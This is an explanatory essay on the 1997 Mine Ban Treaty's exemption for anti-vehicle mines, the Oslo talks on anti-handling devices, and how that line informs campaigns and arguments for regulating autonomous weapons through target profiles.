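# Anti-vehicle mines, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and rules for autonomous weapons

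## What the 1997 treaty banned and what became of the mines it left legal

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Treaty, prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes close. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines, which explode when a car, truck or tank sets them off. States that have joined the treaty may still make, stockpile and lay anti-vehicle mines, subject to more limited rules in a different agreement.

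Diplomats and campaigners who work on rules for autonomous weapons have gone back to that division because a mine resembles a very simple autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human approval. One example is a drone that circles over a road and dives on whatever its software classifies as a tank. A mine also applies force in response to a sensor reading, without anyone deciding at that moment whether it should.

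A pressure mine is buried just below the surface and has a plate as its sensor. When a load presses the plate down past a set threshold, a striker hits a detonator, which sets off the main charge. The threshold determines what can explode the mine (writers on autonomous weapons call such a trigger condition a target profile). If it is set at 150 kg, a car will explode the mine and a person walking over it should not, but a threshold of a few kilograms is low enough for a child to set it off. Anti-vehicle mines typically weigh 5 to 10 kg and are about the size of a dinner plate, according to a talk by Brigadier William Sowry of the Australian Defence Staff in the *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines*, the record of a 2015 meeting that the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) hosted with two UN offices. Instead of a pressure plate,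 some have a rod that a passing hull pushes over, and others have a magnetic, seismic or infra-red sensor. A few of these triggers are sensitive fuzes, meaning that a person could set them off too.

International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, requires each side to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective if its "nature, location, purpose or use" makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A pressure plate measures only weight, and a loaded bus and an armoured personnel carrier both weigh far more than 150 kg. The person who lays the mine therefore has to make the distinction in advance, by choosing the place and keeping civilians out of it, and that judgement becomes out of date when the front moves or the war ends.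 *Anti-personnel landmines*, a teaching text, quotes the campaigner Jody Williams, who made the same complaint in 1997, as saying that once the soldier has walked away, the mine cannot tell a soldier from a grandmother collecting firewood.

### The definitions in Article 2

Article 1 of the treaty, reprinted by the US National Academies in *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, commits each state "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The treaty allows small exceptions for training deminers and destroying stocks. Because the ban is so complete, nearly all the argument is about what counts as an anti-personnel mine.

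Article 2(1) defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and capable of disabling, wounding or killing somebody. Under its second sentence, a mine designed to be set off by a vehicle rather than a person does not count as an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device.

The first sentence classifies mines by what triggers them, so an anti-vehicle mine that kills everyone on a bus falls outside the definition because a vehicle set it off. The words "presence" and "proximity" bring in mines triggered by tripwires and sensors as well as pressure plates, and "designed" means that a mine is judged by how it was designed to be set off. An earlier definition, in the 1996 rules on mines known as Amended Protocol II, was looser and described an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded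 by a person. Those rules belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had opposed the word "primarily" because a maker could claim some other "primary" purpose for a mine that plainly targeted people, as two members of its delegation explain in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998).

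Austria, which drafted the new treaty, removed "primarily" in its March 1997 draft and added the second sentence, on anti-handling devices. That sentence used wording that Germany and more than 20 other delegations had used in 1996 to explain what they thought "primarily" meant. The two changes look like a trade, though Maslen and Herby do not call them one.

An anti-handling device makes a mine explode when someone interferes with it, so that enemy engineers cannot lift it out of the ground. Because a person, by definition, sets off such a device, any anti-vehicle mine that carried one would arguably have become an anti-personnel mine without the second sentence. Article 2(3) limits which devices qualify. A device must be "intended to protect a mine", must be part of the mine, linked or attached to it or placed under it, and must activate "when an attempt is made to tamper with or otherwise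 intentionally disturb the mine". The negotiators argued for days over the last few of those words.

The 1997 treaty does not prohibit, limit or separately define anti-vehicle mines. Article 2(2) defines a "mine" as something that a person or a vehicle sets off, so the drafters considered both kinds, but the prohibitions cover only anti-personnel mines.

### Why the ban stopped at anti-personnel mines

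Campaigners had chosen to target anti-personnel mines years before the treaty negotiations. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992 to seek a ban on these mines, in response to the injuries surgeons were treating in Cambodia, Afghanistan, Mozambique and Angola. John English, a historian and former Canadian special ambassador for landmines, writes in his history of the campaign for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2019) that campaigners had to establish that the mines had little military use and ground the ban in humanitarian law. They found support for the first point among military officers. General Alfred Gray, a retired commander of the US Marine Corps, said, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else." The ICRC concluded in 1994 that the human cost of anti-personnel mines far outweighed their limited military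 utility.

That argument rests on a balance, so it does not automatically apply to a weapon that stops tanks. Nobody in the official process seems to have tried to extend it. The treaty's scope had been fixed months before delegates met in Oslo. The UN General Assembly resolution of December 1996 that urged states to negotiate (157 in favour, none against, 10 abstentions) concerned anti-personnel mines. So did the Brussels Declaration of June 1997, which governments had to support to get a vote in Oslo. The Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* recorded at the time that the declaration's 97 signatories included 13 of NATO's 16 members and the key European mine producers.

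There is little evidence for the plausible view that extending the ban to anti-vehicle mines would have kept more states out of the treaty. The firmest statement is from the United States. On 17 September 1997, the day before the conference adopted the treaty, the White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997) insisted that a treaty on anti-personnel mines "must not ban anti-tank mines". But the United States stayed out of the narrower treaty too, so its objection does not show that the narrow scope kept any state in. Maslen and Herby's history records no proposal to add anti-vehicle mines and no delegation threatening to leave over one. The CCW provides better, though indirect, evidence, because governments there could not even agree nine years later that anti-vehicle mines should be detectable. However, the CCW requires consensus, so a few states can block a decision, while the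 Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds vote.

### Oslo, September 1997

The fullest account of the talks on anti-handling devices comes from Stephen Goose, deputy head of the ICBL delegation. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, published it together with a Human Rights Watch fact sheet. Goose was an advocate in the talks, and his account supports the reading of the treaty he wanted governments to adopt.

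The conference opened on 1 September under Jakob Selebi of South Africa, who formed five working groups on the difficult articles. Thomas Hajnoczi of Austria, who was mainly responsible for the draft treaty, chaired the group on definitions. About 28 governments, the ICBL and the ICRC attended its first meeting on 3 September.

The United States wanted to keep its mixed systems, canisters that hold anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. Its delegates proposed to treat the anti-personnel mines in them as anti-handling devices, because they were there to protect the anti-tank mines. They also argued that these systems endangered civilians less than the anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices that the draft already allowed. Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not allow such anti-vehicle mines if an innocent act would set off the device. The negotiators eventually rejected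 the American proposal.

On 4 September the group discussed the definition of an anti-handling device in Article 2(3). The draft had copied Amended Protocol II, which defines it as a device that activates on an attempt "to tamper with the mine". Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", and Norway proposed changing that to "or otherwise intentionally disturb". Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (for the Organisation of African Unity) backed Norway, as did the ICBL and the ICRC; Sweden backed the British version. Britain asked for time and accepted "intentionally" the next day. The United States reserved the right to return to the issue.

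The word matters because the exemption in one paragraph depends on the definition in the other. Suppose a farmer's hoe knocks an anti-vehicle mine and a mechanism inside it fires. Under the British wording, the mechanism is an anti-handling device because it responds to disturbance, so the mine keeps its exemption. Under Norway's wording, a mechanism that fires at an accidental knock is not an anti-handling device, so the mine loses its exemption. According to Goose, Norway's supporters said repeatedly that this was the purpose. They held that an anti-vehicle mine that explodes from an unintentional or innocent act is an anti-personnel mine and is therefore banned by the treaty.

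This reading has a weakness, because losing the exemption only returns the mine to the first sentence of Article 2(1), where the test is whether the mine was designed to be exploded by a person. A government could answer that it designed its mine for tanks, whatever else might set it off. Australia's intervention in the Committee of the Whole, the plenary body, on 8 September bears on this point. Australia stressed the value of a record of proceedings for later interpretation and asked the committee to recognise a clear consensus that the convention prohibits anti-vehicle mines *functioning* as anti-personnel mines. No delegation objected. The committee agreed all of Article 2 on 9 September, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September.

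Maslen and Herby were also in Oslo, and their shorter history confirms much of this. They report the failed American exception, and they report that "a number of States" invoked a "doctrine of the innocent act". Under that doctrine, a mechanism so sensitive that a mere touch detonates the mine is not an anti-handling device, and the mine counts as an anti-personnel mine. But they credit the added language, including the word "intentionally", to a British proposal and don't mention Norway's amendment. They attribute the doctrine to some states, while Goose writes that the whole conference accepted it. The Australian initiative they mention concerned improvised devices, on the principle that anything that functions as an anti-personnel mine is one. The two accounts agree that the reading was raised and had support, but the claim that every government accepted it rests on Goose's report that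 no one objected.

After Oslo, few governments acknowledged it publicly, according to the Landmine Monitor fact sheet, which dates from the treaty's first years. Human Rights Watch reviewed the anti-vehicle mines that treaty members and signatories had produced and identified those that might explode from an unintentional act. It concluded that any use of tilt rods, tripwires, breakwires or contact wires appeared to be prohibited, but it had too little data to judge magnetic, acoustic and seismic triggers. Its list of mines "of primary concern" has thirteen French entries. The list also includes mines with tilt rods and breakwires from Austria, which drafted the treaty and chaired the working group. Human Rights Watch did not declare any particular mine illegal and asked governments to clarify their views.

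### The rules for the mines left legal

Anti-vehicle mines remained subject to Amended Protocol II and the general law of war. Under the protocol's rules for all mines, parties may not aim mines at civilians or place them indiscriminately. They must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, give advance warning unless circumstances do not permit, record where the mines are, and clear them without delay once active hostilities end.

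The protocol's stricter technical rules cover anti-personnel mines only. These mines must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron. If soldiers lay them by hand without a mechanism that eventually disables them, they must keep them inside a marked, fenced and monitored area. The only rule specific to anti-vehicle mines, Article 6(3), covers those that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. It requires a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up that deactivates the mine, but only "to the extent feasible". Peter Kolarov of UNODA called this a "rather soft prohibition" at the 2015 meeting. Soldiers may therefore lawfully bury an anti-vehicle mine that is almost entirely plastic and will stay live for decades.

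Seven states, including the United States, Britain and Germany, proposed a separate protocol on anti-vehicle mines before the CCW's 2001 review conference. It would have limited the mines' lifespan and required them to be detectable. The conference did not adopt it and referred the subject to a group of government experts, who worked from 2001 to 2006 and produced a full draft. States still disagreed about detectability and how long the mines could stay active, and the draft failed at the next review conference in November 2006. Its failure also left no binding rule requiring anti-vehicle mines to be laid inside marked perimeters or prohibiting sensitive fuzes.

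It is strange that the talks broke down over detectability. Armies that run into a minefield usually want to breach it quickly by mechanical means, so Sowry concluded in a presentation that mines that can't be detected have limited military value. Undetectable mines mainly burden deminers, who have to find every mine.

Twenty-five states responded to the collapse with a political declaration, promising to take steps towards adopting the draft's practices as national policy, and one more state made its own declaration. These declarations impose no legal duty on any state, including those that made them. The United States told the 2015 meeting that it used only detectable anti-vehicle mines and had fitted all of them with self-destruct and self-deactivation features, so some practice either changed or already matched the draft.

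Attention then moved to cluster munitions. CCW members discussed anti-vehicle mines again at an expert meeting in 2012 but then could not agree on any further work. The campaign group Article 36 criticised the 2012 talks. In November 2015 UNODA, the UN Mine Action Service and GICHD tried to restart discussions with an informal one-day meeting, attended by representatives of more than 50 states. Some participants suspected an attempt to weaken the armed forces of certain countries. The hosts hoped for action at the CCW's review conference in December 2016, but the conference produced no protocol on anti-vehicle mines.

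### Casualties and closed roads

The newest global casualty figures combine all types of mine with unexploded shells, grenades and cluster munition remnants, so they do not show how many people anti-vehicle mines killed or injured. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Landmine Monitor 2026 counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives the breakdown as at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that about 84% of the casualties were civilians and that Myanmar (1,891 casualties) and Syria (1,602) had far more than other countries.

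Figures for anti-vehicle mines alone are older. In 2015 GICHD and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute began to log incidents from government data, mine action authorities and media reports. For the first three quarters of that year they found 137 incidents, which killed 232 people and injured 259. That is about 3.6 casualties per explosion, as one would expect when the victims share a vehicle. Civilians made up 54% of the casualties. The true numbers were probably higher, because many accident reports leave out the type of mine, which is hard to establish after the blast. GICHD expected its count to rise as it added sources.

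In some places anti-vehicle mines had become a bigger problem than anti-personnel mines. In Cambodia they caused more than 57% of landmine casualties from 2010 to 2014, according to the Cambodian government's contribution to the 2015 meeting. The Khmer Rouge had laid them on rural roads and forest tracks that were little used for years, until farmers arrived with ploughs and harvesters.

Casualty counts also miss people who stay at home. South Sudan's figures were relatively low in 2015 because insecurity kept people from travelling, and the UN's mine action staff there expected casualties to rise with peace. A very small number of mines can also keep people from travelling. The demining charity HALO Trust found an average of one anti-vehicle mine every 26 kilometres on roads in Angola, and one for every 50,000 square metres it cleared near Herat in Afghanistan. In Somaliland, 162 of the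 180 hazardous areas left in 2015 were roads, totalling 1,119 kilometres, and the mines in them often contained hardly any metal. HALO estimated that if those mines had had metal cases, Somaliland could have been free of mines by 2012 and donors would have saved about $30 million. This is the clearest estimate of what the lack of a detectability rule has cost, though it comes from one organisation and covers one territory.

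### Membership in late 2026

The treaty had 166 members at its peak in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal that December, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026. Together these are the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five countries cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the security of their region. Lebanon acceded in the spring of 2026, and the treaty took effect for it on 1 November, according to Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that supports mine survivors. Counting the five withdrawals and Lebanon's accession, the treaty has 162 members. Russia, China, India and the United States have never joined.

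What the five departing states regained is the freedom to use anti-personnel mines. They could lay anti-vehicle mines all along.

Ukraine is still formally a member of the treaty. Article 20 lets a state withdraw on six months' notice, but a state that is at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine has instead notified the UN that it is suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Landmine Monitor has found that Ukrainian forces have used anti-personnel mines. Russia has used them widely throughout the invasion.

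## How Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots use the line between the two kinds of mine

In August 2019 Richard Moyes published *Target profiles*, a discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that presses for public scrutiny of weapons. CCW members had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, by then in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), but still disagreed about which weapons the discussion should cover. France and Germany wanted to consider only fully autonomous weapons, which they said did not yet exist. Switzerland argued that a weapon could be very simple in design and still highly autonomous in its critical functions. Moyes prefers the broader view, which includes landmines, and uses them as his main example.

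### Weapons that attack a "what"

Moyes sorts weapons by what their user has to specify. With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, the commander specifies a "where and when". To hit an enemy depot, for example, the commander specifies its coordinates and a time, and the weapon needs no description of a depot. Other weapons apply force to a "what". The commander chooses an area and a period, and within them the weapon strikes whatever produces the right sensor readings. Landmines, naval mines, missile-defence systems and some anti-armour munitions already work this way. Some guided missiles fall in between, because an operator first picks out the particular object to hit and a sensor then steers the missile to the point of impact.

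Every weapon that attacks a "what" follows what Moyes calls the sensor-analysis-force process. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, and a mechanism or computer compares the data with stored conditions. If they match, the weapon applies force at that time and place, without anyone looking at the data first. In a pressure mine, the plate, a spring and the explosive perform these steps in turn. In an anti-armour munition, an infra-red sensor may replace the plate, and a stored heat-shape may replace the spring.

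The target profile is the set of conditions in the middle step. It stands in for what the designer wanted to hit, but never matches it exactly. Moyes draws this as two overlapping circles, one for the things the user intends to attack and one for the things that match the profile. Anything that matches the profile but is not an intended target gets hit by mistake. For a weapon tuned to the sound of individual enemy ships, there may be very few such things. In the Article 36 podcast *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) mention missile-defence systems that fired on civilian aircraft because the aircraft matched their profiles.

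Mistakes also become more likely the longer a weapon operates and the more objects it encounters. Suppose one civilian vehicle in a hundred matches a profile. A weapon that encounters one civilian vehicle has a 1% chance of striking it, but if it encounters a hundred, the chance that it strikes at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This is why Moyes wants commanders to know everything that matches a profile, including things its designer never meant to hit. He thinks it would be wholly unsatisfactory for a commander to explain the destruction of civilian vehicles by saying that nobody knew they matched.

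### What weighs more than 150 kilograms

In the paper's example, an anti-personnel mine fires at anything over 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine at anything over 150 kg. The higher threshold gives a narrower profile because fewer things are that heavy, but it still includes cars, buses, ambulances, tractors, harvesters, horses, cattle and motorbikes with their riders. The ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) contains an estimate of 175 to 225 kg for an army dispatch rider with weapon, equipment and motorbike. A farmer, a sack of rice and the motorbike carrying them to market could together weigh as much.

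The profile also misses some of the vehicles that armies want to stop. Experts at the ICRC meeting pointed out that reconnaissance vehicles can spread their weight on soft ground, sometimes pressing on it less than a person does. They cited the Pookie, a Rhodesian vehicle with a ground-bearing pressure of only 2.5 kg.

Many real anti-vehicle mines have lower thresholds than the one in the paper. On the podcast, Moyes put the figure at "maybe 30, 50 kilograms or more", against 5 or 10 kg for an anti-personnel mine. Anti-vehicle mines discussed at the ICRC meeting fire at 10, 25, 30, 45 or 50 kg, so an adult, and in some cases a small child, could set one off by stepping on it. Some of the experts strongly recommended a minimum of 150 kg. Moyes's number is therefore closer to a proposed standard than to what armies own. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling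 Devices* (2002) listed Brazil and Bulgaria as treaty members reported to stockpile mines that work below 150 kg. No member had reported taking any measure to prevent a person from setting off its pressure fuzes.

Even a threshold of 150 kg may be too low to prevent a person from setting off a mine. A pressure plate responds to force, and a moving person presses harder on the ground than one standing still. In 2001 the British charity Landmine Action published *Civilian Footsteps*, for which the Sports Biomechanics Research Group at Loughborough University examined whether ordinary movements could set off an anti-vehicle mine. According to Human Rights Watch, people running, skipping or getting down from a truck could exert far more than the equivalent of 150 kg. Moyes quotes the *New Statesman* in an endnote as reporting that a skipping child could do so "quite easily".

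This is plausible. A weight of 150 kg exerts a force of about 1,470 newtons. A 35 kg child standing still exerts about 340, so the landing would have to exert a little over four times that force for an instant. But the *New Statesman* and Human Rights Watch reported the result without the measured forces, and a real fuze under a layer of soil may not respond to a brief peak as a laboratory instrument does. The tests are good evidence that 150 kg is not a safe margin, but weaker evidence about how often a child would set off such a mine.

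The ICBL introduced the study to treaty members in Geneva in May 2001. Two months earlier, the defence minister John Spellar had told the UK Parliament that none of Britain's five types of anti-tank mine contravened the treaty, but he declined to disclose their fuze types.

### The disputes over triggers

Moyes argues that states have already accepted that rules can address target profiles. Negotiators in Oslo argued about anti-handling devices, and CCW delegates later argued about sensitive fuzes. Both groups worried that these mechanisms would bring an anti-vehicle mine's profile too close to that of an anti-personnel mine. Diplomats could presumably negotiate in the same way over the heat signature that sets off a drone.

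The ICRC's experts went through the triggers one by one. Several thought that an anti-vehicle mine with a tripwire as its only fuze should count as an anti-personnel mine, since a pull of 1 to 4 kg sets it off. They found it hard to imagine a tilt rod that would still do its military job if a person could not activate it. Some governments acted on similar concerns. Human Rights Watch counted five treaty members that had destroyed their tilt-rod fuzes or committed to doing so: Canada, France, Hungary, Mali and the United Kingdom. Italy decided that the MIFF, an air-delivered anti-vehicle mine with a magnetic fuze, was an anti-personnel mine and listed it for destruction. Germany, which owned the same mine, apparently decided that it was not an anti-personnel mine.

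Two treaty members could classify the same mine differently because no binding rule specified which triggers were too sensitive. According to the Mine Ban Convention's *Meeting Report* (2001), the ICRC held in the discussion after the experts' work that any anti-vehicle mine detonated by a person's proximity or contact is an anti-personnel mine under Article 2. Several states preferred to talk about best practices, one suggested leaving the matter to the CCW, and another wanted to revisit Article 2. CCW states then failed to agree on a rule of their own. So Moyes is right that states have treated a weapon's trigger as a legal boundary, and some of them destroyed fuzes because of it, but they have seldom turned that boundary into a precise obligation.

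The experts were also trying to distinguish vehicles from people, which is easier than distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones. They observed that a magnetic fuze would almost certainly fire under a civilian car or tractor, and they recommended only that it not respond to less metal than a vehicle contains.

### The ban as a precedent

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) presents the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent for prohibiting sensor-based weapons that target people "as opposed to other objects". It adds that even the CCW has stricter rules for anti-personnel mines than for other mines. The campaign, then a coalition of 180 organisations in 68 countries, wanted to prohibit weapons whose target profiles are intended to represent people, whether by weight, heat-shape, movement or biometric features.

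This ban is part of a larger policy. The campaign wants a general obligation to keep meaningful human control, which means that a person understands the weapon well enough, and limits its use enough, to judge and answer for each attack. It also wants to prohibit systems that nobody can meaningfully control and systems that target people, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons through positive obligations. The ban on systems that target people would apply however good the human control is, but a system that targets vehicles could stay legal if its users kept meaningful control of it and obeyed existing law.

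The mine ban is a sound precedent for the form of this rule. It shows that states can prohibit a class of sensor-triggered weapons according to whether the intended target is a person or a vehicle, and that most states will join. Maya Brehm's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, adds other rules that protect people from weapons that may lawfully be used on objects, including customary limits on incendiary weapons. The mine ban is less helpful as a precedent for the campaign's reasons, because it rested on a long record of civilian injuries, and autonomous weapons that target people had no comparable record in 2021. The campaign noted that militaries were not using these weapons extensively and counted this in favour of its proposal, since few armed forces would have to change what they did.

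### Dignity, and the people inside vehicles

The campaign's main reason is moral. A sensor detects weight, warmth or outline, and the weapon attacks whatever produced the reading. Moyes argues that this reduces people to data points and kills them without anyone having considered them as human beings. He applies the argument to soldiers as well as civilians, so it would hold even for a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

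Brehm explains that the missing consideration is whether to fire at all. The law permits an attack on an enemy soldier but does not require one, so a human attacker with a lawful target in view can still choose not to fire. A profile fixed in advance removes that choice. It may also leave nobody able to explain afterwards why a particular person died, and she regards that explanation as part of treating people justly.

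Artillery is a difficult case for this argument, because a gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it either. Moyes's classification suggests an answer. Somebody judged that the trench was a proper target at that moment, but nobody makes that judgement about the particular time and place at which a mine explodes. This is a good answer, but it makes the objection apply equally when the weapon hits a lorry, because the human decision is missing then too.

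There are also practical reasons for treating people separately. A tank remains a tank, but a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains legal protection at that moment, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses it for a time. Moyes doubts that any sensor could detect these changes reliably. If a weapon instead attacked everyone in an area, its user would have to keep all civilians out, and the campaign objects that this shifts the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians. These reasons support a distinction between people and tanks much more strongly than one between people and "anything over 150 kg".

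One objection is that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside them. Brehm notes that the ICRC made this point about buildings, vehicles, ships and aircraft in the debate on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots acknowledges that vehicles may contain people, but replies that the profile in such a weapon is not specifically designed to target people, and that meaningful human control and the law of war would still apply. Moyes similarly separates his argument against profiles that identify people from an argument against harm to people as an outcome.

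This reply is consistent with the dignity argument, which was always about how the weapon selects someone. It is less convincing when a vehicle is worth attacking mainly for its passengers. An army that programs a drone to hit troop carriers wants to kill troops, and the drone uses the truck's outline as a sign of soldiers, much as an anti-personnel mine uses 10 kg of pressure as a sign of a foot. Passengers on a civilian bus get nothing from the reply except the promise of other rules. Brehm concedes much of this, writing that many of the objections apply equally to weapons aimed at objects, whose use may be justifiable only in limited circumstances that nobody has yet defined.

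### The warning from 2012

Article 36 wrote *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) when the CCW was about to take up anti-vehicle mines again. The paper starts from the fact that there are only two ways to stop a victim-activated weapon from hitting civilians. Either the trigger must not respond to them, or they must stay away from the weapon. Article 36 considers the first extremely difficult, if not impossible, and calls weight "a very poor proxy for military status". Each method of keeping civilians away also fails in some way. Fences decay, and people under pressure ignore warning signs. A mine that switches itself off after a month protects civilians fully only if none of them come near it during that month.

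According to the group, CCW members never insisted on excluding civilians completely. They were prepared to weigh that exclusion case by case against military necessity, and some of their proposals allowed certain mines outside marked or monitored areas. Those mines could hit civilian vehicles, so the question became whether the expected harm was proportionate. The proportionality rule in the law of war applies to attacks on a military target that somebody has already identified. Such an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

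The 2012 paper applies the same approach to weapons that move. Suppose a commander releases armed drones over a road network for a week, with a warm engine as their target profile, and expects them to destroy fifteen army lorries and five civilian cars. Someone who had to judge each strike could not knowingly approve an attack on a civilian car. But if the whole week counts as a single deployment, the commander weighs the five cars against the fifteen lorries once, before the first drone takes off. Article 36 warned that this reasoning would allow weapons to strike military and civilian vehicles "at random", provided someone had estimated that the deployment was proportionate overall.

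This is an extrapolation, and the paper does not attribute it to any government. A state could also reply that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, however favourable the balance, though existing law is less clear than that reply suggests. Brehm notes that most commentators accept that one "attack" can cover a series of strikes on several targets, and Moyes found that states in the CCW had not said how they interpret the law on weapons whose target profiles cover both civilian and military objects.

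The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. That distinction is used as a model for rules on autonomous weapons, while the later history of anti-vehicle mines is used as a warning. The two arguments are consistent only if binding rules also cover the autonomous weapons that a ban would leave out, as the campaign's policy requires. The CCW talks failed to produce new rules on anti-vehicle mines, and the same could happen with autonomous weapons. Brehm cites a German army position paper from October 2019 that suggested a ban on lethal systems aimed at people would be enough.

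Much also depends on how strict the other rules are. Moyes proposes that users should control the area, the duration and the number of strikes so that a commander can fulfil the legal obligations attached to an attack. A commander who believes that the law allows one judgement for the whole week could claim to meet this requirement. Moyes also rejects merging several distinct military objectives into one. If states adopted a rule against such merging, it would close this gap. He suggests prohibiting the use of a weapon where civilian and military objects that match its profile are mixed together, which would ground the drones in the example. His alternative, requiring that civilians be effectively excluded, is weaker because it relies on the fences and warnings that his organisation criticised in 2012.

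These proposals would forbid several uses of mines that the CCW still allows. One is laying an anti-vehicle mine on an open road, where buses and army lorries both travel and match the same target profile. A mine that stays live for decades would also break Moyes's proposed rule that the human judgement must be recent enough to fit the circumstances when the weapon fires. An anti-vehicle mine inside a guarded fence, with a mechanism that disables it after a few weeks, could remain lawful.

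## The case for keeping anti-vehicle weapons legal

Campaigners won the ban on anti-personnel mines partly by showing that armies gained little from them. That would be hard to show for anti-vehicle mines after the summer of 2023, when Ukraine's counter-offensive ran into vast Russian minefields in the Zaporizhzhia and Donetsk regions. Frank Sauer writes in *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024) that anti-tank mines played a crucial role in stopping Ukraine from breaking Russia's land bridge to Crimea. According to Cranny-Evans in *Mine warfare looms large as peer warfare returns to the cards* (2024), Russian troops often stacked the mines two or three deep and used rockets to re-lay minefields that Ukrainians had cleared. Ukrainian minefields also worked against Russian attacks.

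An anti-vehicle minefield can be useful without destroying many tanks. It slows attackers so that other weapons can hit them, or pushes them onto a route that the defender's guns already cover. It also lets a few troops hold a long front, which matters to small countries that border Russia. A treaty that banned anti-vehicle mines would have required its members to give up far more than the 1997 treaty did.

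Nobody can say from the Ukrainian evidence how much the anti-tank mines achieved alone, because the minefields worked together with artillery and anti-tank missiles, and Russian troops often laid anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank mines to hinder clearance. Stacking and re-laying mines also takes huge numbers of them, which favours cheap mines with crude triggers.

### A German mine and its imagined successor

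Sauer, head of research at a strategy institute of the German armed forces' university in Munich, argues that better sensors would make anti-vehicle mines safer for civilians. His example is the PARM, a German mine from the 1980s that stands on a tripod beside a road and fires a warhead into the side of a tank. Its trigger is a thin fibre-optic cable across the road, and a sensor measures the light passing through it. Squeezing the cable dims the light. A car can cross safely, but a tank squeezes the cable enough to fire the mine. Tank tracks also often destroy the cable, which fires the mine too.

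States already accept that the PARM selects its own target, so for Sauer the only remaining question is how well it does so. The mine can select the wrong target, for example when a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre presses unusually hard on one spot of the trigger cable.

He then imagines a PARM with AI and the target profile of a Russian T-72 tank. A camera checks the silhouette, tracks and turret, and picks up the heat of the engine and exhaust. A microphone checks the sound, and the cable still checks the weight. The mine fires only if all of these match the profile, and soldiers can switch it off by radio. Its users could better predict what it would hit and could stop it, so Sauer concludes that it would give them more meaningful human control than the old PARM does. He limits this conclusion to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks.

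Combining sensors could make a mine much less likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four checks wrongly accepts 3% of civilian lorries. If their errors are independent, all four accept the same lorry with a probability of 0.03^4, or about one in 1.2 million. Requiring all four to agree also means missing more tanks. If each check recognises 95% of T-72s, all four recognise only 0.95^4, or about 81%. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a tracked excavator is heavy, hot and loud, so it could fool several checks together.

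### Two errors about the treaty

Sauer writes that the treaty exempts anti-tank mines only if they have no anti-handling devices, but Article 2(1) exempts them even with such devices. Sauer may have been thinking of the Oslo reading, though that denies the exemption only to mines with mechanisms that an innocent touch can set off. The ICRC (2003) defended the Oslo reading, arguing that it would be absurd to forbid killing a person with a small mine and permit it with a larger one.

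The difference affects mines that armies are buying now. The Czech army has ordered the Finnish Sentry mine, which has a mechanism that detonates it if someone tries to clear it without authorisation, according to Militarnyi's *Czech Republic procures smart anti-tank mines*. The treaty's text allows the Czech Republic, a member, to own this mine provided the mechanism responds only to deliberate interference, although Sauer's account would rule it out.

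Sauer also writes that the PARM is compatible with the treaty because it deactivates automatically after a time. But the treaty's treatment of anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines does not depend on whether they deactivate. Russia's *Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2006), which objects to new CCW rules, lists self-destruction and self-deactivation among the features a new protocol would require and estimates that compliance would cost more than $200 per mine.

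Neither error weakens Sauer's comparison between the old PARM and a better one. But he does not discuss whether a person could set off the old PARM by breaking its cable. If destroying the cable fires the mine, the cable works partly as a breakwire, and a person might be able to break it. Landmine Monitor (2005) records that Germany itself, in CCW talks in 2003 and 2004, supported the view that breakwires, tripwires and tilt rods are inappropriate because no design can prevent a person from setting them off.

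### How accurate would the mine have to be?

Sauer asks whether one false positive in a million would be safe enough, or whether the standard should be one in ten million. The answer depends on how much traffic passes the mines. Suppose an army places ten mines along a road that 2,000 civilian vehicles use each day, and keeps them armed for 30 days. If every vehicle passes within range of every mine, there are 10 × 2,000 × 30 = 600,000 encounters. The expected number of wrongful detonations is then 0.6 at one false positive in a million, and 0.06 at one in ten million.

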